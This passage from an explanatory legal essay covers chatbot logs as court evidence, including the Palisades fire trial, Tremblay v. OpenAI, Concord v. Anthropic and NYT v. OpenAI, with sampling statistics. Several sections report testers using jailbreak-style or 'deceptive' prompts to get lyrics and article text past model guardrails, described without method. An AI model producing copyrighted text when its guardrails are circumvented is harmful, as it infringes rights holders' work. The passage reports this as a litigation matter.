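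That theory covers only what Rinderknecht typed. Prosecutors would need another ground for admitting ChatGPT's replies, and they could probably use the one they used for other people's text messages. They offered those messages to show their effect on the reader and to put his own words in context, not to prove that the messages were true. The rule also helps only the prosecution. If a defendant offers his own reassuring prompts as proof of what they assert, they are normally hearsay. Federal Rule 106 partly remedies this by letting him add other statements that fairness requires the jury to consider alongside the prosecution's selection.

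California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* reports that Rinderknecht had more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT. An ATF agent testified that he used it like a "diary" and often requested images of burning forests. According to *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026), his lawyer replied that Rinderknecht had never expressed a desire to set a fire. The lack of such a statement is persuasive only if the search covered the complete history, including anything deleted.

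A genuine record can still be ambiguous. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) quotes a question Rinderknecht typed on the night of the fire, asking whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Investigators thought he was planting an innocent explanation, but he could have been asking anxiously about an accident, and a log cannot show which.

Even an authentic conversation may not reach the jury. Rinderknecht had told ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible, but the judge barred testimony about that act (Miami Herald, *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*). The first jury split 10 to 2 for acquittal, and TechSpot (2026) reports that one juror did not think the ChatGPT logs proved anything. A second jury convicted him on the two remaining charges on 20 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting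 deadly Palisades Fire*). *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that those jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, so the conviction should not be credited to his chats.

### What an account export leaves out

A family with access to an account can request an export, but it contains much less than the provider can keep. The comparison below uses ChatGPT's export. Companies choose most of the fields in their server logs, apart from any that European or other logging rules require, so the last column describes what a log can contain.

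| Field | Account export | Provider's server log |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts and replies still in the account, often with regenerated versions | The same, and possibly text that a filter blocked before display |
| Time | Usually a time for each message | Times for each request, often with network address and device |
| Model version | Often a short model name that may cover several versions | The exact version |
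| System prompt | Mostly missing, though the user's custom instructions may appear | The full instructions, or a reference to a dated copy |
| Memory | No dependable record of which notes the model received for a given reply | The notes as they stood at that moment |
| Safety-filter results | Missing or empty | Scores, categories and any action taken |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Missing | Present until the provider erases them |

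The safety-filter row matters when the family claims that the company knew about the danger. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Anyone can score text with the moderation tool that OpenAI offers developers, but scores computed afterwards would not prove what the live system registered at the time or whether an employee saw a warning. Proving either would require the company's own records.

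Deleted chats are the most urgent records to preserve. OpenAI normally erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, unless a legal duty or a court order, such as the one in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, requires it to keep them. A family that finds the account two months after a death may already be too late to save them. Their lawyer should send the company a written demand to preserve the records before working on the export.

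### How a provider certifies its records

Besides the certification for machine-generated records under Rule 902(13), a federal litigant can use Rule 902(11), which covers ordinary business records. A custodian, an employee who knows how the company keeps its records, signs a statement that the company made the record at or near the time of the events it describes, kept it in the regular course of business and made such records as a regular practice. The opponent can still argue that the record is untrustworthy because of its source or how the company prepared it.

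In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors relied on such a certificate from a Facebook custodian to authenticate chats that they attributed to the defendant. The appeals court held that the custodian could confirm that messages had passed between certain accounts at certain times, but not who had written them. The court still upheld the chats' admission because other evidence linked them to the defendant, including testimony from people who had exchanged messages with him.

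The same limit should apply to a chatbot user's prompts, because someone else may have used the phone. But the provider's own system produced the replies, and a qualified employee can explain how it generated and stored them. A custodian who certifies a log therefore speaks with more authority about ChatGPT's replies than about the user's prompts.

### Subpoenas, warrants and heirs

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of a user's communications. The exceptions include the user's consent, but courts have held that a civil subpoena is not one of them. Someone who wants another person's conversations for a civil case will therefore usually do better to demand an export from the user.

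Police normally use a search warrant to get the contents of an account. They can obtain basic subscriber details with a subpoena, and can require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek further legal process. They may also be able to get the same conversation from a suspect's phone, which normally requires a warrant too but does not have to involve the provider.

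How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, and a person who types to ChatGPT is not writing to another human. The Act protects data held for storage or processing only if the provider isn't allowed to access it to provide other services, so conversations that a company can use to train its models might not be protected. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for content anyway, so the uncertainty probably matters most in civil cases.

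Heirs need a legal representative who can consent for the dead user. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could give that consent, so the Stored Communications Act did not forbid Yahoo to release his emails, but the court did not order Yahoo to release them. Most US states have since adopted a model law that lets an executor get the contents of communications only if the user agreed, for instance in a will or an account setting. Without that agreement, the executor may get no more than a list of who communicated with whom and when, which would be nearly useless for proving what a chatbot said.

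The Raines avoided these obstacles because they could open their son's phone. Adams's executor is in a weaker position because the account was Soelberg's, and her estate cannot consent for him. The surest solution would be for the executor to get consent from whoever represents Soelberg's estate, then demand the records from OpenAI in discovery.

### When the defendant keeps the log

A provider's log is usually better evidence of a single reply than anything the user has, because the company creates it before there is a dispute and the user cannot edit it. Companies also produce logs that hurt them, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. In a criminal case, the provider typically has little stake in the outcome, so its log is even stronger evidence.

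The log is not conclusive when the defendant owns it. The company decided what to record and how long to keep it, and its employees extract the rows that the other side receives. Even an honest extract can omit the system prompt or the original version of an edited reply. If a company says that a dead teenager rewrote a character's words, the family should ask for the edit records and question someone who knows how the software created them. If a company destroys evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, but the family first has to show that the evidence existed.

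A second copy makes the log much easier to trust. The Raines can compare their printouts with OpenAI's transcripts message by message, and any difference would need an explanation. Adams's executor could make a more limited check using Soelberg's videos. Every exchange visible in them should appear in the log, unless Soelberg had deleted it or altered what was on the screen. A match would support the log's record of those exchanges, but the executor would still have to rely on OpenAI for the conversations Soelberg never filmed.

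## Undisclosed test prompts and the size of a fair sample: Tremblay v. OpenAI and Concord v. Anthropic

Adam Raine's parents sued over conversations that took place before anyone was planning a lawsuit, but copyright owners often create their evidence themselves. They or their lawyers open an account, ask the chatbot for a book or a song, and attach the incriminating replies to the complaint. The replies may be genuine and may well match the provider's log. The parties then fight over the prompts that produced nothing useful, which the complaint leaves out.

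### One success and an unknown number of tries

The headphones customer's 85% chance of getting "60" within twenty tries comes from a general formula. If a prompt yields the damaging text with probability p in each fresh conversation, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a reply has a 1% chance of appearing on each try (p = 1%), a tester who tries 300 times (n = 300) has about a 95% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.99^300). About 99 out of 100 users who each tried once would not see it.

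| Chance of success per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A complaint that shows one success without giving the number of tries is compatible with every row of this table. It proves that the model can produce the text, but the rate could be one in ten or one in a thousand. Knowing the number of tries narrows the range considerably. One success in 300 suggests a rate of about 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 1.8%.

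The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is rarely true in real testing. A lawyer who gets a refusal rewords the prompt, so later attempts may do better than early ones. The number of tries then indicates how hard the tester had to work. The other side also needs the wording of the prompts to judge whether an ordinary user would ever have got the same reply.

A single output that copies a song may be enough to show one copyright infringement, but an allegation that a chatbot readily reproduces lyrics, or that its safeguards don't work, is a claim about how often it produces such outputs.

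### Tremblay: the failed summaries

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. An exhibit to their complaint showed prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the books, along with its replies. They argued that the summaries were so accurate that the model must have retained knowledge of the books.

OpenAI asked for the rest of the testing records, including the prompts and outputs that did not support the authors' claims, the testers' account information and any documentation of the process. The authors offered only the full threads behind their published examples, which OpenAI called cherry-picked. If ChatGPT had invented the plot in nine summaries out of ten, the one accurate summary would be weaker evidence that it had learned from the book.

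The Tremblay plaintiffs relied on the work-product doctrine, a US rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. An opponent can obtain fact work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no practical way to get an equivalent. Opinion work product, which covers a lawyer's impressions and legal theories, is almost impossible to obtain. A party can lose protection by using the material in court, because it would be unfair to rely on the helpful part and hide the rest.

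On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the plaintiffs to hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. According to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024), he considered the account settings and failed tests "more in the nature of bare facts" than opinions. He held that even if this material revealed something about the lawyers' thinking, the plaintiffs had waived protection by putting a large subset of their results in the complaint. *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, 2024) identifies two further reasons: the failures were relevant to OpenAI's defence even if the plaintiffs had no use for them, and OpenAI could not replicate the tests without the settings and exact prompts.

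Illman was only partly right about replication, since a model can answer differently even when the prompt and settings are identical. But OpenAI might have learned from the settings whether custom instructions had influenced the replies, which it could not learn by running its own tests.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on 8 August. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her reasoning that the prompts were opinion work product because they were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained counsel's opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT". OpenAI could get them only if the lawyers' impressions were at issue and its need was compelling, and it had shown neither. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still had to disclose all the prompts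 and outputs behind the successful tests in their complaint. The case has since moved to New York, where it was in discovery in April 2026.

The reversal is easiest to justify for the wording of the prompts. A sequence of failed prompts can show which passages the lawyers expected the model to have memorised and which theories they gave up. A temperature setting or a count of tries reveals much less about their thinking, so neither seems to deserve the same near-absolute protection.

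Whether test prompts are protected from disclosure also depends on who wrote them and why. Inside Class Actions, a litigation blog, contrasts *Tremblay* with *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 ruling about a client who had used an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff held that neither the work-product doctrine nor attorney-client privilege protected the results. A plaintiff who experiments with a chatbot before hiring a lawyer may therefore have to disclose the unsuccessful attempts.

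### Concord: 4,659 records and the ones left out

The same argument came up in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where the parties argued it over three rounds. Music publishers including Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced the lyrics on request. The suit originally covered 500 songs and now covers 499.

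By May 2025 the publishers had disclosed about 4,659 prompts with their outputs, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. That number doesn't show how often their attempts succeeded, because nobody outside the publishers' team knew whether the prompts came from 5,000 tries or 500,000. Anthropic asked for the rest. One request covered every prompt the publishers had entered into Claude for any purpose, with the account, system prompt, temperature, date and time. Anthropic argued that the publishers' claim of easy, large-scale copying would fail if their successes had "required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

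Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused the request in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She agreed with *Tremblay* that failed prompts and their settings are work product. The publishers had waived some protection by using their successful ones in court, but she found the scope of that waiver harder to decide. Under Ninth Circuit law, a waiver extends only as far as fairness requires. The publishers had so far cited the records as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear how they would prove that infringement was easy or widespread. She allowed Anthropic to ask again for specific facts once the publishers had committed to specific arguments.

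### How the guardrails changed the ruling

They did so in the autumn, over Claude's guardrails, which are meant to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers say that Anthropic added the guardrails only after they sued. Guardrails also bear on whether Anthropic is responsible for what its users do. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the court let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output their lyrics and profited from it.

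The publishers planned to show that the guardrails were ineffective, partly by pointing to lyrics that their own investigators had obtained. In her order of 12 October, van Keulen held that this justified limited disclosure, because if the publishers presented the times the guardrails failed, Anthropic had to be able to present "the number of times its guardrails did not fail". Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes the ruling and sets out what the publishers had to disclose. Anthropic had already given them a random sample of 5 million Claude records, some of which came from the publishers' own testing. The publishers had to count those records and state how many had produced lyrics and how many had met a guardrail or otherwise failed to produce them. They also had to provide general figures for their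 whole investigation.

Anthropic presumably held many of the failed attempts, because the testers had used its service. It could not distinguish those attempts from other users' conversations, so it asked for the testers' usernames and email addresses. Van Keulen refused, because they would have given the company "the key it needs to unlock the door" to the prompts she had protected.

The parties returned to court within weeks over another set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the disputed songs. Van Keulen ordered the same three counts for that set but barred Anthropic from asking about them in depositions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

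On 4 December van Keulen (2025), in *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing*, called for the complete deposition transcripts of three witnesses and set a hearing for 16 December. Two days after the hearing she gave Anthropic much more, granting in part its requests for prompts and outputs. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, the publishers now acknowledged that their investigator and client witnesses would testify at trial to having obtained lyrics with prompts that "anyone could do", even with the guardrails in place. The judge thought this testimony would raise obvious questions about how the successful prompts differed from the failures and whether the testers had tried jailbreaking (using tricks to get around a model's restrictions). Anthropic could not cross-examine the witnesses properly without seeing their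 prompts.

| Publishers' tests | What Anthropic could obtain |
|---|---|
| Before the suit | Counts of results, but no undisclosed prompts |
| After the suit, by investigators and client witnesses | Counts, plus every prompt and output, including failures |
| After the suit, by lawyers | No prompts |
| Within the 5 million sample | Counts of results |

The second row includes prompts that lawyers wrote and then gave to an investigator or client witness, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* notes. Under *Tremblay*, those prompts would have been almost fully protected from disclosure. But this time a witness was going to tell a jury what happened when he used them.

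The publishers said they wanted their pre-suit tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic infringed knowingly. Van Keulen thought the exact wording of failed prompts would add little on those points, and that a ratio of successes to failures would be enough for cross-examination. She wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...".

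The two sides also disagreed about how to count outputs in which Claude had apparently made up lyrics. Anthropic might call such an output a failed attempt, while the publishers might call it a distorted copy. The judge therefore ordered separate counts for positive results, disputed results, successful guardrails and other outputs that did not infringe, and she admitted that the categories were partly subjective.

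### Whether plaintiffs should have to disclose failed tries

Anthropic's best argument is that only the tester can say how many prompts were tried. An investigator who succeeds with 1% of prompts and one who succeeds with all of them can show a jury identical exhibits. Anthropic also compared bare counts to the basic description that a party must give of any document it withholds as privileged. That comparison seems right, because it is hard to see how an opponent could reconstruct a legal theory from "300 tries, 3 successes".

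The publishers had a stronger case against handing over the prompts themselves. Lawyers ought to investigate before they sue, and they may test less thoroughly if the defence can use every failed test as evidence. The results could also mislead, because a lawyer may deliberately try strange prompts to learn what the guardrails block. If 290 of those prompts were refused, that would not show that the chatbot would also refuse a customer who simply asks for a song's lyrics. The publishers made a similar objection about the 15,000 records, arguing that Anthropic might use figures from a targeted search to draw conclusions about Claude in general.

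Van Keulen's December compromise is sensible on the whole, but a count without the prompts doesn't show what kind of requests succeeded. One success in a hundred plain requests gives the same ratio as one in a hundred elaborate jailbreaks, though the two results have very different implications for ordinary use. The publishers also did the counting themselves, and Anthropic could not check their figures for the protected tests. A neutral expert could help by reading the prompts in confidence and reporting how many were plain requests, but van Keulen did not order such a review.

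Even complete disclosure would show only how often the publishers' testers obtained lyrics. The court needed customers' conversations to find out how often customers ask for lyrics and receive them.

### How large the sample had to be

Anthropic had six months of Claude conversations, from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025) puts the total at hundreds of millions of records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) records that both sides accepted that evidence of Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but that searching the whole dataset raised problems of feasibility and burden. In that March 2025 order, Judge van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample. Chen, Anthropic's data scientist, pointed out that statisticians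 apply that phrase to test results, and took the judge to mean a representative sample large enough to estimate how often users ask for lyrics.

The size of such a sample depends on three numbers. The first, p, is the share of records expected to contain what the parties are looking for. The second, z, reflects the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The third, r, is the error allowed, as a fraction of p. For a random sample of n records, the standard error of the estimated share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that distance equal to r × p and solving for n gives:

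n = z²(1 − p) / (r²p)

Anthropic assumed that 0.006% of records were requests for lyrics, so p = 0.00006. The publishers accepted this figure for the calculation. With z² = 3.8416, the formula becomes n = 64,023 / r².

| Relative error r | Records needed | Lyric requests expected in the sample | Margin around 6 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1.0 million | 61 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 11.3% | about 5.0 million | 301 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
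| 5% | about 25.6 million | 1,537 | 5.7 to 6.3 |

A sample of a million records may be too small, because only about sixty of them would be of interest and the precision of the estimate depends on those sixty. Halving the error would take four times as many records.

Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million records and the publishers proposed 24.5 million, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). The publishers based their figure on a 5% error. The basic sample-size formula gives a slightly larger number for that error, and a correction for the finite size of the dataset could account for the difference.

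Each side's position on sample size fit poorly with its view of the case. Anthropic pointed out that the publishers had alleged that countless users asked Claude for lyrics, yet wanted a sample big enough to catch very rare events. The publishers answered that the case involved many kinds of prompt, some much rarer than others, and gave the example of an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. That was a reasonable answer, because if only one lyric request in ten led to an infringing reply, a sample of 5 million would contain about 30 such replies, and the error on that rate would be about 36%.

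Van Keulen chose 5 million because the experts' positions overlapped. At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted errors between 5% and 25% and Chen accepted errors between 10% and 50%, so both accepted 10% to 25%. Van Keulen settled on about 11.3%, near the strict end of that range, to balance the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. She probably started from a round 5 million and worked backwards, since 11.3% is an odd percentage to choose.

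A mistake by Claude may have pushed the judge towards the larger number. Chen's declaration cited an article with a nonexistent title and authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's lawyers admitted that their side had used Claude to format citations, and that Claude had given a real article this false title and list of authors. The judge struck out the paragraph that defended the 25% error and wrote that the episode damaged the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision.

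### Half before the suit and half after

Anthropic had to draw the 5 million records at random from two periods. Half came from 22 September to 18 October 2023, the day the publishers sued, and half from the following day to 22 March 2024. Van Keulen had already insisted in March that the sample cover both periods and keep each output with its prompt. She did not explain why the halves should be equal, but the parties could use them to compare Claude's behaviour before and after the lawsuit, which allegedly led Anthropic to add the guardrails in dispute.

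A simple random sample of the whole six months, which Anthropic wanted, would have made that comparison difficult. The period before the suit lasted 27 of the 183 days, so it would have supplied only about 740,000 of the 5 million records if usage had been constant, and fewer if Claude was gaining users. The relative error for that period would have been at least 29%. With 2.5 million records from each period, it is about 16% for both.

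The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed days before and after the complaint. Chen objected that this could confuse weekday habits, product updates or the publishers' own testing with normal use. Random selection within each period avoids most of these problems, but the sample could still include the publishers' tests, so Anthropic later wanted them counted.

Splitting the sample equally between the periods before and after the suit does make an overall average harder to calculate. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 records were lyric requests before the suit and 5 in 100,000 afterwards. Averaging the two halves gives 7.5, but if the earlier period held 15% of all the conversations, the true figure for the six months would be 5.75. Anyone who quotes a single rate from this sample has to weight each period by its number of conversations.

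The March order also barred Anthropic from arguing that the sample was not a statistically significant representation of the six months. Van Keulen gave no express reason, but the circumstances suggest the bar was meant to stop Anthropic from avoiding the full search and then dismissing any unwelcome result as unrepresentative. Anthropic had objected to searching everything, the judge had largely preferred Anthropic's approach to sampling, and the company would be drawing the records from data that only it could see. The bar is fairly narrow, since Anthropic can still dispute whether particular outputs infringe, whether publishers' agents prompted them, or whether Claude's behaviour in early 2024 indicates anything about later versions.

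The 15,000 records from the keyword search cannot be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic picked them for their connection to the disputed songs. But the publishers said they would rely on them as evidence of infringement by real users, and a reply to a customer unconnected to the case is much harder to blame on an investigator's manipulative prompts. To protect customers' privacy, van Keulen let Anthropic replace their names with codes, provided that it kept a key.

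### Preserving 500 million records, and the state of the case

The next sample could be far larger. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and outputs, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Anthropic must keep 250 million randomly selected records from before 28 January and 250 million from between that date and 24 March, plus any records from the period that contain certain relevant terms. Music publishers filed a second lawsuit on 28 January 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), so the order appears to repeat the before-and-after design.

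An order to preserve records does not require anyone to hand them over or read them, so it can reasonably cover a hundred times as many records as an order to produce them. The larger set is also more likely to include very rare outputs. If Claude gave a certain reply once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 5 million would probably miss it, while 500 million records would contain about fifty examples. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a New York court went beyond preservation and ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, to which OpenAI (2025) objected.

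No court has yet decided what this evidence proves about Claude. In March 2026 the publishers asked District Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed their copyrights through both training and outputs. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Claude's outputs indisputably copied lyrics, whether users asked for a song directly or prompted it in other ways. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replied in April that training on lyrics is fair use, a US exception to copyright, and that users cause any lyric outputs. If users are responsible, it matters a great deal whether the user was a customer or the publishers' investigator.

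Lee heard the motions on 21 October and had not ruled by 24 October. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing in late October, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a federal judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs, apparently those in the second suit, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The first suit, which involves the 5 million records, still has no known ruling on the merits.

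## Conversation logs against purpose-built prompts: The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times also began its case with outputs that its own side had obtained from a model. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles and that the models could reproduce them. Engineers use the term "regurgitation" for output that repeats training text word for word or nearly so. The Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis brought similar suits. Judge Sidney Stein now handles the cases together, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most evidence disputes. The argument about outputs has since largely moved from the Times's own examples to tens of millions of ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT.

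### Exhibit J and the "deceptive prompts"

Exhibit J to the complaint contains a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing text from Times articles. A tester gave the model the opening of each article, and the exhibit prints the model's continuation beside the original. The exhibit doesn't show how many prompts failed to reproduce an article's text.

OpenAI objected to how the Times had obtained the outputs, but did not call them forgeries. In a January 2024 blog post, *OpenAI and journalism*, it described regurgitation as "a rare bug" and accused the Times of manipulating its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. OpenAI was harsher in its motion to dismiss the following month, alleging that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products with "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use, and that the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts". Ian Crosby, a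 lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

The tester clearly steered the model, but how much that matters depends on what the Times wants to prove. A model that was not trained on an article cannot continue it word for word for several paragraphs, whatever the prompt. The examples are therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned those articles. They are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT gives readers a free substitute for a subscription, since most people who want an article don't already have part of it to paste in. Some do, because a paywalled page often displays the opening. The complaint also includes a simpler prompt, in which the user mentions being blocked by the paywall and asks for the first paragraph.

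A later filing suggests where OpenAI may have got its figure for the number of attempts. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI*, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the court papers call the publishers, say that shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched for the Exhibit J examples in the logs of its API, the interface through which developers send prompts directly to a model. If OpenAI found the tester's account there, it could have counted the failures itself, which Anthropic could not do in *Concord*. If "tens of thousands" meant 20,000, a hundred successes would be a rate of one in 200. That is low for a determined tester but thousands of times higher than any rate OpenAI later found in ordinary conversations.

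The publishers also allege that OpenAI has destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, and if OpenAI did not save the tester's records first, the best independent check on Exhibit J is gone, and OpenAI has to ask the Times for the information.

In March 2026, OpenAI asked Wang to order production of the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and to allow questioning of the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The Times could cite *Tremblay* and *Concord* to argue that the failed prompts are protected. The consultant may have further protection, because Federal Rule 26(b)(4)(D) normally bars a party from questioning an expert whom the other side hired for the lawsuit but will not call as a witness, unless there are exceptional circumstances. There is no known ruling on OpenAI's request.

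By then the publishers had other experts running far larger tests. A party generally has to disclose what a testifying expert relied on, so OpenAI can examine the prompts and settings behind those results much more easily than those behind Exhibit J. The Times may never need to show the exhibit to a jury.

### Preserving chats that users had deleted

In January 2024 the Times reminded OpenAI in writing to preserve outputs that repeated training material. A year later, after learning that OpenAI was still erasing chats, the publishers asked for a court order. Wang at first refused to require "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. But on 13 May 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI from then on to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

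Three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she repeated a hypothetical she had put to the parties in January. In it, a ChatGPT user finds a way around the paywall to get Times articles, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the searches. If many people did this, the surviving chats would contain less copied text than the deleted ones, and even a very large random sample of the surviving chats would understate the rate of copying.

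OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Law360 reports that on 26 June Stein refused to overturn the order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the ongoing duty that October, with exceptions.

Wang ordered a sampling exercise to test whether deleted chats contain more news text. OpenAI searched a set of recent chats before erasing or compressing them. The results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' memorandum, so outsiders still can't tell whether her worry was justified.

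### From 120 million logs to 20 million, and then 88 million more

The publishers originally asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

The reduction made their estimates less precise, because precision for a rare event depends on the number of instances found. OpenAI's expert eventually found 24 instances in the smaller sample, for a relative margin of error of about 40%. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would have contained about 144, for a margin of 16%.

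OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million conversations. In a letter of 14 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) defended its alternative of finding potentially relevant conversations by methods including n-gram matching, which searches for shared runs of consecutive words. Ten days later, in its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs.

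The alternative would have protected many people's privacy, but the publishers would have seen only the conversations that OpenAI's search found, and could not have checked what it missed. A search for matching runs of words can miss a close paraphrase, or a passage in which the model changed every fifth word.

Wang had ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, given the protective order, she was not persuaded that users' privacy was at risk. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He gave less weight to users' privacy because they had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI, and he noted that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

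On 9 March 2026 Wang added 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they predate OpenAI's filter for blocking regurgitation. Conversations from before the filter can help distinguish what the model would recite from what the finished product let through. The publishers identify two sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had collected for its own regurgitation tests, known internally as Project Giraffe.

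### The July 2026 sanctions motion

The publishers mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to design one. The publishers say Monaco's testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had already built such tools. They also say OpenAI had stripped personal details from the 78 million conversations by June 2023.

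On the logs themselves, they allege that OpenAI:

- compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable;
- erased billions more that users had deleted or had chosen not to save;
- went on deleting after the May 2025 order, and so lost more than a million conversations already chosen for the sample;
- replaced these with other conversations, along with 731,402 that it said had suffered a "processing error";
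- delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions.

The publishers' figures for the replacements are slightly inconsistent. They count a million conversations (5% of the sample) and another 731,402 (3.7%), which add up to about 1.7 million, or nearly 9%. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, they put the total at 10% and more than two million.

At a hearing in January 2026, Wang calculated that there were more than a thousand redactions per conversation and said they had made the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. Wang also found that OpenAI's objections had impeded Monaco's first deposition, and she ordered a second. She has not found that OpenAI lied about its search tools or deleted logs to hide evidence.

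OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence, according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI called its conduct routine for such heavily fought cases. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the older conversations came from the same body of data as the 20 million and were less representative. In May 2026 it said the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025. The publishers say OpenAI had in effect buried the set among the training data.

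The motion was still pending on 16 October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), and no later ruling is known.

### The rule on lost electronic evidence

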